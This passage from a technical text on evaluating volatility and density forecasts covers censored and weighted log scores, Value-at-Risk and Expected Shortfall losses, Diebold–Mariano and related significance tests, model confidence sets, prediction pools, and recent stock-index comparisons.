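This is proper because it is still a log score, only applied to a coarser outcome, and the earlier proof by Jensen's inequality goes through unchanged. Two forecasts that agree below c get the same score on every day, whatever they look like above it. For a general weight between zero and one, the score becomes

w(r) ln f(r) + (1 − w(r)) ln(1 − ∫ w(x)f(x) dx).

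Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, split the score into two parts. For a return in the tail,

ln f(r) = ln[f(r)/F(c)] + ln F(c).

The first term scores the shape of the tail, given that the return is in it. Diks and colleagues also proposed using this term alone, as the conditional likelihood score. The second term and, on the other days, ln(1 − F(c)) score the forecast probability of landing in the tail. Without them, a model that implies falls of more than 2% once a month could get the same score as one that implies them once a decade.

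The next table shows the expected gain or loss per day from misstating the tail under each of the three scores. It uses the earlier example, with normal returns and a threshold of −2%.

| Forecast | Weighted log score | Conditional likelihood | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail density doubled | +0.016 | 0 | −0.007 |
| All probability in the tail | +0.086 | 0 | −∞ |

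In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the censored score restores the correct ranking of the forecasts. With the right tail above 1.64 as the region of interest, the mean score is −0.164 for the correct forecast, −0.204 for the overall distribution and −2.205 for the extremist.

The threshold must be the same for every model. If it is each model's own 5% quantile, a forecaster can influence which returns the researcher censors. De Punder and colleagues show the effect for a score that keeps the exact outcome only inside each forecast's central region and otherwise awards the log of the probability left outside. With 10% left outside and standard normal outcomes, a forecast with half the true variance averages −1.28, better than the true forecast's −1.34. More outcomes fall outside the narrow forecast's central region, but the penalty for each is capped. In their study of stock returns, they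 avoid this problem by taking the threshold from past returns in the estimation window.

### Whether focusing on the tail helps

A proper tail score still uses less information than the ordinary log score, and Lerch and colleagues doubt that focusing on the tail justifies the loss. They tested a correct normal forecast against a Student-t with five degrees of freedom, choosing the sample size so that the expected number of outcomes in the left tail was five. A threshold of −2.5 requires about 800 observations, and the censored score uses the exact values of only about five of them. With thresholds far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than those based on the weighted scores.

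The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. If one of two fully specified distributions is true, a test based on the ratio of their likelihoods detects the difference at least as often as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. The log of that ratio is the total difference in log score.

Holzmann and Klar reply that in practice both forecasts are usually wrong. In one of their simulations, the outcomes are standard normal. The first forecast's left tail is too fat and the second's right tail is too fat, so each is correct on the other side of zero. The two are equally good by the ordinary log score, but a user who cares only about the right side should prefer the first. With 100 observations and a threshold near zero, the first is significantly better by the censored score in about 60% of samples, and by the ordinary log score in 2.5%, which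 is no more than chance.

Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, and they concern different users.

Someone who wants the best description of returns as a whole should use the ordinary log score, which also uses more of the data. A tail score makes sense for someone who would accept a model that is wrong about gains if it is right about losses.

De Punder and colleagues extend censoring to other scores by censoring both the forecast and the outcome, then applying any strictly proper score. With the log score, this gives the censored likelihood score. With CRPS, they move every return above the threshold to the threshold before scoring. For a single tail, the resulting score equals an existing version of CRPS that integrates only over the tail.

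De Punder and colleagues also prove a local version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When two hypotheses each specify the density only in the tail, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the censored likelihoods. A test based on the conditional likelihood is not the most powerful, because it does not use how often returns reach the tail. The theorem requires one of the two densities to be exactly right within the tail. If both are wrong, there is generally no single best test, so they turn to experiments.

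The main comparison uses six models to forecast daily S&P 500 returns from 1996 to 2022 with a rolling window of 1,000 days. The models are GARCH, a GARCH model with a stronger response to falls, and realized GARCH, each with either normal or Student-t innovations. The comparison applies four scores at six thresholds, from the 1% to the 25% quantile of past returns, and computes a model confidence set for each of the 24 combinations. This set contains the models that a sequence of tests cannot distinguish from the best.

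For one-day forecasts, censored scores gave a strictly smaller set of models than conditional scores in 75% of cases, and the conditional sets were 2.38 times as large on average. Much of this advantage came from scoring the tail probability. When de Punder and colleagues added Holzmann and Klar's term for that probability to the conditional scores, the figures fell to 38% and 1.20. They found a similar pattern for US inflation and Dutch temperatures. A smaller set is only useful if the models it leaves out are worse. Nobody can verify this on real data, but in their simulations, tests with censored scores compared well with the alternatives. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes R software for such scores, which covers weighted versions of the log score and CRPS.

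### Scoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

Banks often need only one or two numbers from the forecast distribution. Let v be the Value-at-Risk at level a, expressed as a return, so that the forecast probability of a return below v is a. The quantile score is

QS = (a − 1{r < v})(r − v),

where 1{r < v} is one if the return is below v and zero otherwise. Lower values are better. At the 1% level, each percentage point by which the return falls below v costs 0.99, and each point above v costs 0.01.

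These unequal penalties make the true quantile the best forecast. A small increase in v raises the loss by 1 − a per unit if the return is below v and lowers it by a per unit if the return is above. The two effects cancel on average when the probability of a return below v is a.

Counting the days with returns below v is a common check, but it isn't enough. A forecaster could state a Value-at-Risk of −50% on 99 days out of 100 and +50% on the remaining day, and returns would fall below the forecast on exactly 1% of days. The average quantile score would be 0.99, compared with 0.027 for the correct forecast of normal returns with a volatility of 1%.

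Expected Shortfall, the expected return at or below v, has no such score of its own: no loss function is minimized in expectation by the true Expected Shortfall for every distribution. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that suitable losses do exist for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall together. If e is the forecast Expected Shortfall and both forecasts are negative, a widely used version is

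L = 1{r ≤ v}(v − r)/(a|e|) + v/e + ln|e| − 1.

A lower loss is again better. When v is the true quantile and E is the true Expected Shortfall, the expected loss is E/e + ln|e| − 1, which is lowest at e = E. This has the same form as QLIKE, with Expected Shortfall in place of the variance.

A model can lead on the log score and trail on both of these losses. Take the earlier example in which innovations are Student-t with ν = 8 and the true volatility is 1%. Model A has the right variance and a normal shape, and model B has the right shape and a variance 20% too low. At the 1% level, the results are:

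| | True distribution | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in log score per day | 0 | 0.0153 | 0.0094 |
| Value-at-Risk | −2.51% | −2.33% | −2.24% |
| Expected Shortfall | −3.11% | −2.67% | −2.78% |
| Days with returns below Value-at-Risk | 1.00% | 1.38% | 1.60% |
| Expected quantile score | 0.0311 | 0.0314 | 0.0318 |
| Expected joint loss | 1.135 | 1.159 | 1.167 |

Model B has the better log score, but model A has the better quantile score and joint loss. A's thin tails worsen its log score, but the quantile score doesn't use the density. On a day with a return of −5%, the quantile score depends only on the distance between the return and the forecast quantile v, and the two models differ by only 0.08. B's low variance has a larger effect on the quantile score because it brings v too close to zero every day.

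With a threshold of −2%, B also leads on the censored likelihood score, by about 0.003 a day. But this score evaluates the density in the tail, so it does not establish which forecast gives the better 1% Value-at-Risk. A researcher who needs that measure should therefore report the quantile score itself.

Comparisons of forecasts on real returns can also differ between the tail and the whole distribution. Hoogerheide and colleagues found that GARCH models forecast the left tail of stock index returns better when estimated by Bayesian methods than by maximum likelihood. Holzmann and Klar compared GARCH models with normal, Student-t and skewed Student-t innovations on the S&P 500 and Deutsche Bank shares from 2009 to 2016. No model was best overall, but they could identify the best one for predicting losses with the weighted scores.

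The quantile score needs a great deal of data. In the example, A's expected lead over B is only 0.0004 a day and would take about 2,350 days, or more than nine years, to reach two standard errors.

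## Testing whether a difference in scores is more than chance

Suppose that model A's log score averages 0.01 a day higher than model B's over 1,500 days, for a total lead of 15 points. B might still have scored higher over another 1,500 days. The chance of that depends on how much the daily score differences vary around their mean.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Let d_t be A's log score minus B's on day t, and d̄ its mean over n days. Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed dividing the mean by its standard error:

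DM = √n × d̄ / ω̂,

where ω̂ estimates the standard deviation of the daily differences, adjusted for any correlation between days. If the expected difference is zero and n is large, DM is approximately standard normal and falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of samples. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic, and credit its instant success to its simplicity and to the wide range of losses it can handle.

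If the differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.25 and are uncorrelated, the standard error is 0.25/√1,500 = 0.00645 and the t-statistic is 0.01/0.00645 = 1.55. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

If we interpret the 15 points as a difference in log marginal likelihoods, they would be overwhelming evidence for A, but only if one of the two models were true. The t-statistic doesn't require either model to be true. It measures only whether the average lead is large compared with its day-to-day variation.

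A t-statistic of 1.55 doesn't show that the models are equally good either. If A's true lead is 0.01 a day, a researcher needs about 4,900 days, or 19 years, of data for an 80% chance of a significant result. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) interprets a similar result correctly. On 966 days of S&P 500 data, two sets of neural networks had larger squared errors than a naive forecast that repeated the latest value, with Diebold–Mariano statistics of 1.35 and 1.15. The paper concludes that the test period was too short to show a difference, not that the networks were as accurate as the naive forecast.

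### Allowing for autocorrelation

Diebold and Mariano originally recommended the plain sample variance for one-day forecasts, because the errors of an optimal one-day forecast are uncorrelated. Volatility models are not optimal. If a model's variance forecast is too low this week, it will probably be too low next week as well, and the score differences will be correlated. The usual remedy is to estimate

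ω² = γ_0 + 2 Σ (1 − j/M) γ_j,

where γ_0 is the variance of d_t, γ_j is its covariance with its own value j days earlier, and the sum runs over lags shorter than the bandwidth M. Econometricians call the square root of this estimate, divided by √n, a Newey–West standard error.

The choice of M matters because small autocorrelations add up. If the autocorrelation is 0.02 at each of the first 50 lags, no single one is detectable in 1,500 days, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.026. But together they triple ω² and reduce the correct t-statistic from 1.55 to 0.89. A common rule sets M at 8 for this sample size, which would typically give a t-statistic of 1.45. A more cautious rule sets M at 51 and gives 1.10.

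*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes software for tests that use the larger bandwidth and raise the critical value to allow for the noise in ω̂. With 1,500 days and M = 51, the critical value is 2.06 instead of 1.96. With the 126 days of a half-year crisis period, it is 2.32.

Shin and Schor compare professional forecasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters to show how the test can behave in a short sample. Three standard versions of the test found a significant difference, with statistics between 2.24 and 2.79. Four versions designed for short samples did not, with statistics between 1.83 and 2.26 (the critical value for the 2.26 is 2.64). When the two groups disagree, Shin and Schor recommend relying on the short-sample versions, because simulations show that the standard versions reject the null hypothesis too often in short samples.

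### Comparing methods or comparing models

A researcher can ask whether two models forecast equally well at their best parameter values, or whether two forecasting methods do so with the parameters they estimate. Kenneth West set out a test for the first question in 1996. Giacomini and White set out one for the second, and they count the estimator and the window length as parts of the method.

The answers can differ when the window is short, as in the earlier example of three extra parameters whose estimation error outweighed their benefit. Someone who wants to know whether returns have a certain feature should compare models, while someone who has to forecast tomorrow's return should compare methods.

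Diebold (2015) points out in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts. He argues that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for comparing models.

West's approach tests a hypothesis about forecasts made with the best parameters, but the actual forecasts use estimated ones, so the standard error needs an adjustment. Bao and colleagues note that the log score usually avoids this complication. If researchers also fit by maximum likelihood, small estimation errors have almost no effect, because the expected score is flat at the best parameters. This argument requires a large estimation sample, and it doesn't apply when researchers fit by maximum likelihood but evaluate by CRPS.

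### Nested models and the fixed window

Giacomini and White's theory requires a window that doesn't grow. To see why, suppose model B is GARCH(1,1) and model A adds one parameter whose true value is zero. Econometricians say A nests B.

With an expanding window, A's estimate of the extra parameter approaches zero, so the two forecasts converge. The score differences and their variance then shrink towards zero. The t-statistic becomes a ratio of two quantities that both approach zero, and its distribution need not be normal.

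If the window stays at 1,000 days, the estimate never converges. The score difference keeps a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so the t-statistic behaves normally. But estimation error now lowers A's score by about 1/2,000, or 0.0005, a day. Over 1,500 days, A's t-statistic would be centred near −0.6, even though the two models are equally good at their best parameters. Under Giacomini and White's hypothesis of equal performance, an extra parameter must improve the forecasts by exactly enough to offset its own estimation error.

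The ordinary test is therefore biased against the larger model when it is used to judge whether the extra parameter belongs there. In *DMARIANO*, a thread on a software forum, an econometrician who surveyed these tests with Michael McCracken says that the ordinary test is conservative at short horizons, so if it rejects a small model in favour of a larger one, the larger one is probably more accurate. Their survey found that a bootstrap, which simulates the test's distribution by resampling, is more reliable, but it takes more programming.

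Models can also overlap without one nesting the other, for example if each adds a different term to GARCH(1,1) and neither term matters. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) add a small random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. This stops the ratio from degenerating, so researchers don't have to test beforehand whether their models overlap.

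### Predicting which model will do better

Giacomini and White also test a stronger hypothesis, that nothing known today helps predict which method will score higher tomorrow. The researcher chooses some variables known at the forecast origin, such as a constant and today's score difference, and multiplies each by tomorrow's difference. If the hypothesis is true, each product averages zero. The researcher then regresses a column of ones on the products and multiplies the R² (computed without subtracting the mean) by n. With two variables, the result should exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time if the hypothesis is true.

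A rejection can be useful even if the two methods have the same average score. The researcher can regress the score difference on the same variables and, each day, use the method with the higher predicted score. For volatility models, the day's realized variance is an obvious choice, because one model may do better in calm markets and the other in turbulent ones.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) argues that this hypothesis can't be true when researchers estimate the forecasts' parameters. Under squared error, two different forecasts have the same expected loss on a given day only if the true conditional mean lies exactly halfway between them. The true conditional mean would have to move with the forecasts' estimation errors for that to happen every day.

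Giacomini and White leave out the correction for autocorrelation because unpredictable score differences can't be autocorrelated. But rolling windows on consecutive days share most of their data, so an estimation error that makes today's forecast worse will usually make tomorrow's worse too.

Zhu and Timmermann simulated two forecasting methods with equal average accuracy, using 1,000 forecasts and a 30-day window. With strongly skewed data, Giacomini and White's test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in 35% of samples, and the Diebold–Mariano test with Newey–West standard errors did so in 29%. With mild skewness, both rates were at or below 5%. The simulation used squared error, but score differences between thin-tailed and fat-tailed densities are also strongly skewed.

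The recommended test needs no estimate of ω. It divides the evaluation period into K blocks, computes the mean difference in each, and applies an ordinary t-test to the K means. It wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in only 7% of the strongly skewed samples. However, the test used two blocks, so the t-statistic had to exceed 12.7, which makes a real difference very hard to detect. Ten blocks of 150 days would lower the critical value to 2.26, but neighbouring blocks would then be less independent.

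### A test for log scores

Giacomini (2002), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, developed tests for log scores and applied them to the S&P 500, comparing GARCH forecasts with different innovation distributions. Amisano and Giacomini (2005) extended the work in a paper with the same title. The weighted score they proposed turned out to be improper, but their test avoids this problem when all days have equal weight, because it then compares ordinary log scores. The test statistic is the mean score difference divided by its standard error.

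They describe the unweighted test as an extension of a likelihood ratio test that Quang Vuong proposed in 1989 for comparing two models that may both be wrong. Their version applies to time series and out-of-sample forecasts. It allows the data's distribution to change over time, and the forecasts can come from Bayesian or nonparametric methods as well as maximum likelihood.

Their own application is to US inflation. A Phillips curve relates inflation to the state of the economy. They compared one with constant parameters to one whose parameters switch between regimes, and estimated each by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian methods. The switching model estimated by maximum likelihood gave the best density forecasts, so the estimator mattered as well as the model.

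### White's reality check

A t-test comparing two models is misleading if the researcher picked one of them because it scored best. With 79 independent competitors, all exactly as good as the benchmark, the best one's t-statistic would typically be about 2.4. In 98% of samples, at least one competitor would appear significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether any competitor is better than the benchmark, taking account of how many the researcher tried. The steps are:

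1. For each competitor j, compute its daily score difference from the benchmark and the mean difference d̄_j.
2. Multiply the largest of these means by √n. This is the test statistic.
3. Build an artificial evaluation period by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, using the same days for every model.
4. Compute each competitor's mean difference in the artificial period and subtract d̄_j. This makes every competitor equal to the benchmark on average.
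5. Take the largest result, multiply it by √n, and repeat steps 3 to 5, perhaps 1,000 times.
6. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which this maximum exceeds the test statistic.

Drawing blocks of consecutive days preserves the autocorrelation in the score differences, and using the same days for every model preserves the correlation between models. If 79 competitors are nearly identical, their score differences rise and fall together, so the adjustment for having searched over many models is small.

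### Hansen's superior predictive ability test

The weakness of the reality check is that step 4 treats even a very bad model as if it were as good as the benchmark, so adding bad models raises the p-value. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, leaves a competitor's mean unchanged if it is far enough below zero, so a bad model rarely produces the maximum in the artificial periods. The test also divides each mean by its standard error so that a model with very noisy scores doesn't dominate the maximum.

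In the version that Bao and colleagues used, the cut-off for "far enough" is

¼ × n^(−1/4) × the standard deviation of √n d̄_j.

With 1,500 days and a standard deviation of 0.25, it comes to 0.010 a day.

In their comparison of 80 models, the change mattered when many competitors scored lower than the benchmark, GARCH with normal innovations. On the S&P 500, only six of the 79 competitors scored lower, and the two tests gave the same p-value. On the NASDAQ, 33 scored lower, some by more than 0.03 a day, and Hansen's test gave the p-value of 0.097 reported earlier, against 0.145 from the other test.

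Both tests depend on a complete list of competitors, because a list with only the successful models from earlier papers would leave out part of the search. Hansen and Lunde included a model that, as far as they knew, nobody had used in published work, to measure how well the best of many models could do by chance. Their result for IBM changed between the draft and the version published in 2005, which found that models with a stronger response to price falls clearly did better than GARCH(1,1).

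### The model confidence set

The reality check needs a benchmark, and often there is no natural one. Hansen, Lunde and James Nason proposed the model confidence set, published in 2011, which treats all the models alike:

1. Start with every model in the set.
2. Test whether all the models in the set have the same expected score. One common statistic is the largest absolute t-statistic among all pairs, with a critical value from the bootstrap.
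3. If the test doesn't reject, stop. The models that remain are the model confidence set.
4. If it rejects, remove the model that did worst relative to its standard error, and go back to step 2.

At a 90% confidence level, each test uses a 10% significance level. In large samples, the final set contains the best model with probability of at least 90%.

The table gives an example with four models and 1,500 uncorrelated days.

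| Model | Mean log score | Behind A | Standard deviation of the difference from A | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.400 | | | |
| B | −1.410 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| C | −1.430 | 0.030 | 0.25 | 4.65 |
| D | −1.430 | 0.030 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

With four models, the critical value would be somewhere above 2. The first test rejects, so C leaves the set. Among A, B and D, the largest t-statistic is 1.55, which is too small for another rejection, so all three stay.

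D has the same mean score as C and trails A by 45 points in total, but it stays in the set because its scores vary so much that 1,500 days are too few to rule it out as the best model. Staying in the set therefore doesn't show that a model is good, or as good as the others. A large set often means only that the evaluation period was short or the scores were noisy. Removal from the set is stronger evidence, because it means at least one other model was significantly better.

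The set also depends on the candidates. If all of them are poor, it contains the best of the poor ones. Adding a strong model can remove several members, and adding many similar models can raise the critical value and keep weak models in the set.

### Plotting the cumulative difference

A mean difference of 0.01 could come from a small steady advantage, from one good year, or from a single crash. A plot of the running total

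S_t = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_t

separates these cases. The line rises while A is ahead and falls while B is. A steady slope means a steady advantage, a jump marks a single decisive day, and a change of slope suggests that the models' relative performance has changed. The last point is the difference in predictive log-likelihood.

A plot of the running total can appear to favor one model even when the two are equally good. The total then follows a random walk, which often drifts in one direction for years. If the daily differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.25, the total has a standard deviation of 9.7 points after 1,500 days.

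Choosing the most striking stretch and testing it separately makes a false positive more likely. With about 24 independent quarters of data, there is a 71% chance that at least one quarter shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level, even if the models are equally good throughout.

Proper tests for instability raise the critical value to allow for searching across subperiods. Giacomini and Rossi's 2010 fluctuation test averages the differences in log score between models A and B over a moving window and uses the largest absolute average. It can detect that A was better in the first half of the period and B in the second. The full-sample test misses this because the differences cancel out.

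*A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) uses much shorter moving windows, with critical values from extreme value theory. Short windows can detect brief differences in accuracy. They also make the effect of parameter estimation negligible in large samples, so the test can compare models even if nobody knows how the forecasters estimated them. In the paper's application, professional forecasts of the US economy beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions and were about as good in calmer times. The theory covers losses such as squared error and would need extending before researchers could rely on it for log scores.

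### When one day dominates

The t-statistic relies on the mean difference being approximately normal, which takes more days if the differences have heavy tails. A single day with a very large difference can even lower the t-statistic of the model it favours. Suppose A has Student-t innovations, B has normal ones, and the example at the start also includes a 10% fall in a calm market. A's score on that day is about 37 points higher than B's. This raises A's total lead from 15 to 52 points, but it also raises the standard deviation of the differences from 0.25 to 0.99, so the t-statistic falls from 1.55 to 1.36.

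This is reasonable, because one event is little evidence of how often such events occur. A researcher should report the lead with and without that day, but keep the day in the main result.

The usual test can fail when returns have very heavy tails. A normal density's log score falls with the square of the return, so the variance of the score difference depends on the fourth power. If the innovations follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom or fewer, that variance is infinite and the usual critical values are wrong at any sample size. Testing whether A scores higher on most days would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't reliably identify the better forecast, because even the true distribution can score lower on most days.

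### Many markets, windows and periods

Papers often repeat the same comparison across several markets, window lengths and subperiods. Eight markets, three windows and four periods make 96 tests. At the 5% level, about five would be significant by chance if the models were equally good.

A simple correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At the 5% level with eight markets, the p-value for each market must be below 0.00625. This correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they are for stock markets that fall together.

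Correlation between markets also makes a win in eight markets weaker evidence than eight independent wins. If the score differences have a correlation of 0.5 between markets, their average over eight markets is only as precise as an average over 1.8 independent markets. Researchers can account for this by averaging the score difference across markets on each day and running one test on the daily averages. Markets whose trading hours barely overlap may react to the same news a day apart, which is another reason to allow for autocorrelation.

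Trying several window lengths is another form of multiple testing. A researcher who hasn't fixed one length in advance can compute the test for a range of lengths and use critical values that account for trying all of them.

### Prediction pools

All these tests aim to find the better model, but a forecaster doesn't have to choose one. A prediction pool is a weighted average of the models' densities,

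f(r) = w f_A(r) + (1 − w) f_B(r),

with w between zero and one. Geweke and Amisano show that the pool's total log score is a concave function of the weight, so it has no misleading local peaks and a computer finds the best weight almost instantly.

The lower-scoring model B gets a positive weight in the pool whenever the ratio f_B(r_t)/f_A(r_t) averages more than one over the evaluation days. If A were the true distribution, the expected ratio would be one and B would add nothing in a long sample. When both models are wrong, B can get a positive weight despite a much lower total score, as EGARCH did in the earlier pool with the Markov mixture.

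For small daily differences, the best weight on A is roughly ½ + d̄/Var(d_t). In the original example, without the crash, this is 0.5 + 0.01/0.0625 = 0.66. The pool would score about 5 points more than A over the 1,500 days, and even equal weights would score about 4 points more. Combining the models reduces the need to know which is better, which could not be determined from the t-test.

A pool of three or more models may leave out the best single model entirely. Geweke and Amisano give an example with two days, where the entries are the densities at the observed outcomes:

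| | Model A | Model B | Model C | B and C, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Day 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Total log score | −1.83 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.20 |

Model A has the best total of the three, but adding it to the pool of B and C would lower the pool's score.

The six S&P 500 models discussed earlier show a similar pattern. The best pool gives the most weight to GARCH with Student-t innovations, followed by EGARCH and the Markov mixture. It gives no weight to the stochastic volatility model, although that model's own total was 88 points higher than EGARCH's. EGARCH probably receives weight because it lets falls in the index raise volatility more than rises do, which plain GARCH can't.

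A model's weight doesn't measure how much it contributes to the pool. Removing the mixture model, which has the smallest positive weight, lowers the pool's score by 31.25 points. Removing EGARCH lowers it by 19.47, and removing the Student-t GARCH model, which has the largest weight and the best total score on its own, lowers it by only 15.51.

The best pool scored about 53 points more than the best single model. Bayesian model averaging would have missed most of this gain. It also averages densities, but it weights each model by the probability that the model is true, and with thousands of days nearly all the weight goes to one model.

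As with the earlier pool of two models, recalculating the weights every day from past scores alone lowered the score only slightly, by 3 points. Equal weights on the three models scored within a point of the best pool, though a forecaster in 1976 would not have known which three to choose.

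## What recent comparisons on stock indices found

Zhao and colleagues compared versions of a score-driven model on the S&P 500 over 1,610 trading days, from January 2020 to May 2026. Switching from normal to Student-t innovations raised the predictive log-likelihood by 37 points, and using a neural network to learn the innovation density added three more. These totals follow from the study's mean scores, and the relative sizes of the two gains are similar in most of the other markets studied.

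### Six models on eight indices

Zhao and colleagues compared six models that use the same recursion for the log variance, refitting each one daily on a window of about 16 years. One model has normal innovations and another has Student-t. The other four take their density from a small network, which allows skewness.

The four networks differ only in training. Zhao and colleagues first train a network for 30 or 200 epochs on returns divided by a single overall standard deviation. They then hold its density fixed while they estimate the volatility parameters. This produces two networks, and each also has a refined version, in which 30 further updates adjust the network and the volatility parameters together.

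On the S&P 500, the mean log score was −1.4373 for the normal model, −1.4145 for the Student-t and −1.4126 for the refined 200-epoch network (with the paper's signs reversed). The table gives differences in mean daily log score for all eight indices:

| Index | Student-t minus normal | Refined 200-epoch network minus Student-t | 30-epoch network minus Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.0228 | +0.0019 | −0.0091 |
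| Dow Jones | +0.0202 | +0.0022 | −0.0067 |
| FTSE | +0.0476 | +0.0058 | +0.0028 |
| DAX | +0.0358 | +0.0041 | −0.0029 |
| Euro Stoxx 50 | +0.0378 | +0.0029 | −0.0039 |
| All Ordinaries (Australia) | +0.0139 | +0.0073 | −0.0106 |
| Nikkei 225 | +0.0136 | +0.0017 | −0.0061 |
| Hang Seng | +0.0518 | −0.0053 | −0.0160 |
| Average | +0.0304 | +0.0026 | −0.0066 |

A neural model scored best in seven of the eight markets, and the Student-t model scored best on the Hang Seng. This count overstates the networks' advantage because four of the six models are neural. If all six were equally good, a neural model would still come first in five or six markets by chance. Comparing a single network with the Student-t across all eight markets is fairer. The refined 200-epoch network beat the Student-t by 0.0026 a day on average, or about 4 points over the whole period, which is less than a tenth of the Student-t's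 lead over the normal.

The model confidence sets support the same conclusion. All eight sets excluded the normal model and the 30-epoch network. Three included the Student-t model, and six each included the 200-epoch network and its refined version. However, these are 75% sets, which could exclude the best model in two of the eight markets. At the more usual 90% level, more of the sets might have included the Student-t model.

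A more serious limit is that the networks can raise their volatility forecasts more after a fall than after an equal rise, while the normal and Student-t models they were compared with cannot. In Bao and colleagues' older results for the S&P 500, giving a Student-t GARCH model an asymmetric variance equation raised its score by 0.0221 a day, more than ten times the refined network's lead over the Student-t model on the same index. The periods differ, so this is only a rough guide. But a conventional model with asymmetric volatility might well have beaten all four networks, and without one in the comparison it is hard to say what the networks learned that econometricians didn't already know.

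Zhao and colleagues also trained each network with only one random seed. On the S&P 500, the 200-epoch network and its refined version differ by only 0.0002 a day, so another seed could easily reverse their order.

### Where the criteria part

The normal model had a lower log score than the Student-t in all eight markets, but a better quantile score for 2.5% Value-at-Risk in six of them. It also stayed in seven of the eight confidence sets for the quantile score.

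With a volatility of 1%, the 2.5% quantile is −1.96% for a normal distribution and −2.00% for a Student-t with ν = 8. Because these values are so close, the quantile score depends almost entirely on the volatility forecasts and barely reflects the Student-t's tails. Expected Shortfall differs more, at −2.34% for the normal and −2.57% for the Student-t. On the joint loss for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall, the Student-t beat the normal in seven markets.

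The 30-epoch network is a stranger case. It was outside every full-period confidence set for density forecasts, and on the S&P 500 it finished 18 points behind the best model. But it had the lowest joint loss in six of the eight markets:

| S&P 500, full period | Mean log score | Joint loss at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.4373 | 2.2374 |
| Student-t | −1.4145 | 2.2132 |
| 30-epoch network | −1.4236 | 2.1782 |
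| Refined 200-epoch network | −1.4126 | 2.1895 |

The shape of the 30-epoch network's density probably explains this. On the FTSE, the density has a very sharp central peak, and its outer tails decay more slowly than the other networks' tails. Its largest positive quantiles are well beyond the returns that occurred. The log score penalizes a badly shaped centre and right tail on ordinary days, which account for most returns. The joint loss uses only the two risk forecasts and the return, so it does not penalize those faults, and the fat tails make the Expected Shortfall forecast more extreme.

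The short training's lead may be partly chance, because the refined 30-epoch network also stayed in seven of the eight confidence sets for the joint loss. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on the market, the period and the forecast target, so the lead doesn't make short training a good method for risk forecasts in general.

### Twelve realized measures on 29 indices

In their study of realized measures, posted in 2024 and since revised, Zhao and colleagues give every model a normal density, so differences in score come from the variance forecasts. The neural study, by contrast, changes the shape of the distribution. Zhao and colleagues refit realized GARCH models daily on a window of about 18 years and forecast from January 2018 to June 2022.

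Four new models combine 12 realized measures, which differ in how they sample prices and how they treat jumps and trading noise. One model estimates a weight for each measure along with its other parameters. Another makes the weights follow a flexible curve with only five parameters. The other two use an autoencoder, a network that compresses the 12 measures into a single number and is trained to reconstruct them from it.

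The benchmarks use five-minute realized variance alone, the plain average of all 12 measures, or their first principal component. Another benchmark, based on independent components, gave the same results as the one based on principal components in every market.

On the S&P 500, estimated weights did best, scoring 20 points more than five-minute realized variance and 11 more than the plain average. All point differences here are half the published ones, because the paper's partial likelihood doubles them. In the estimation sample, most of the weight went to measures designed to resist jumps or trading noise, and almost none went to five-minute realized variance.

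The evidence for the new models is much weaker across all 29 markets. One of the four new models had the best full-period score in 17 markets, which is about the number to expect if they and the three distinct benchmarks were all equally good. The plain average beat the estimated weights in 16 markets and led them by about 27 points in total. It beat the larger autoencoder in 23 markets. The new models did better on risk measures, with the lowest quantile score in 23 markets and the lowest joint loss in 23.

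During the Covid-19 crisis, which this study dates from 30 January to 30 June 2020, the new models had the best log score in 26 markets. The next table gives leads over the plain average, in points, for four of the indices:

| Index | Estimated weights, full period | Estimated weights, crisis | Larger autoencoder, full period | Larger autoencoder, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +11.1 | +4.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
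| FTSE | −3.1 | −2.7 | +8.5 | +7.1 |
| Shanghai Composite | −27.3 | +0.8 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| Toronto (S&P/TSX) | +8.3 | +13.7 | −168.7 | +29.2 |

For Toronto, the autoencoder gained 29 points relative to the average during the crisis but lost nearly 200 on the other days. Volatility forecasts that were much too high in calm markets could explain this pattern, lowering the score a little each day and raising it when the market crashed. A comparison limited to the crisis would favor the autoencoder, even though it did worse over the full period.

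The larger autoencoder beat the plain average in 19 markets during the crisis but in only six over the full period. Toronto is the most extreme example of this pattern.

The autoencoder's settings raise another doubt. Zhao and colleagues tuned them extensively to find one specification that would be stable in every market. If any of that tuning used returns after 2017, the forecasts benefited from hindsight.

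### How much the crisis results can bear

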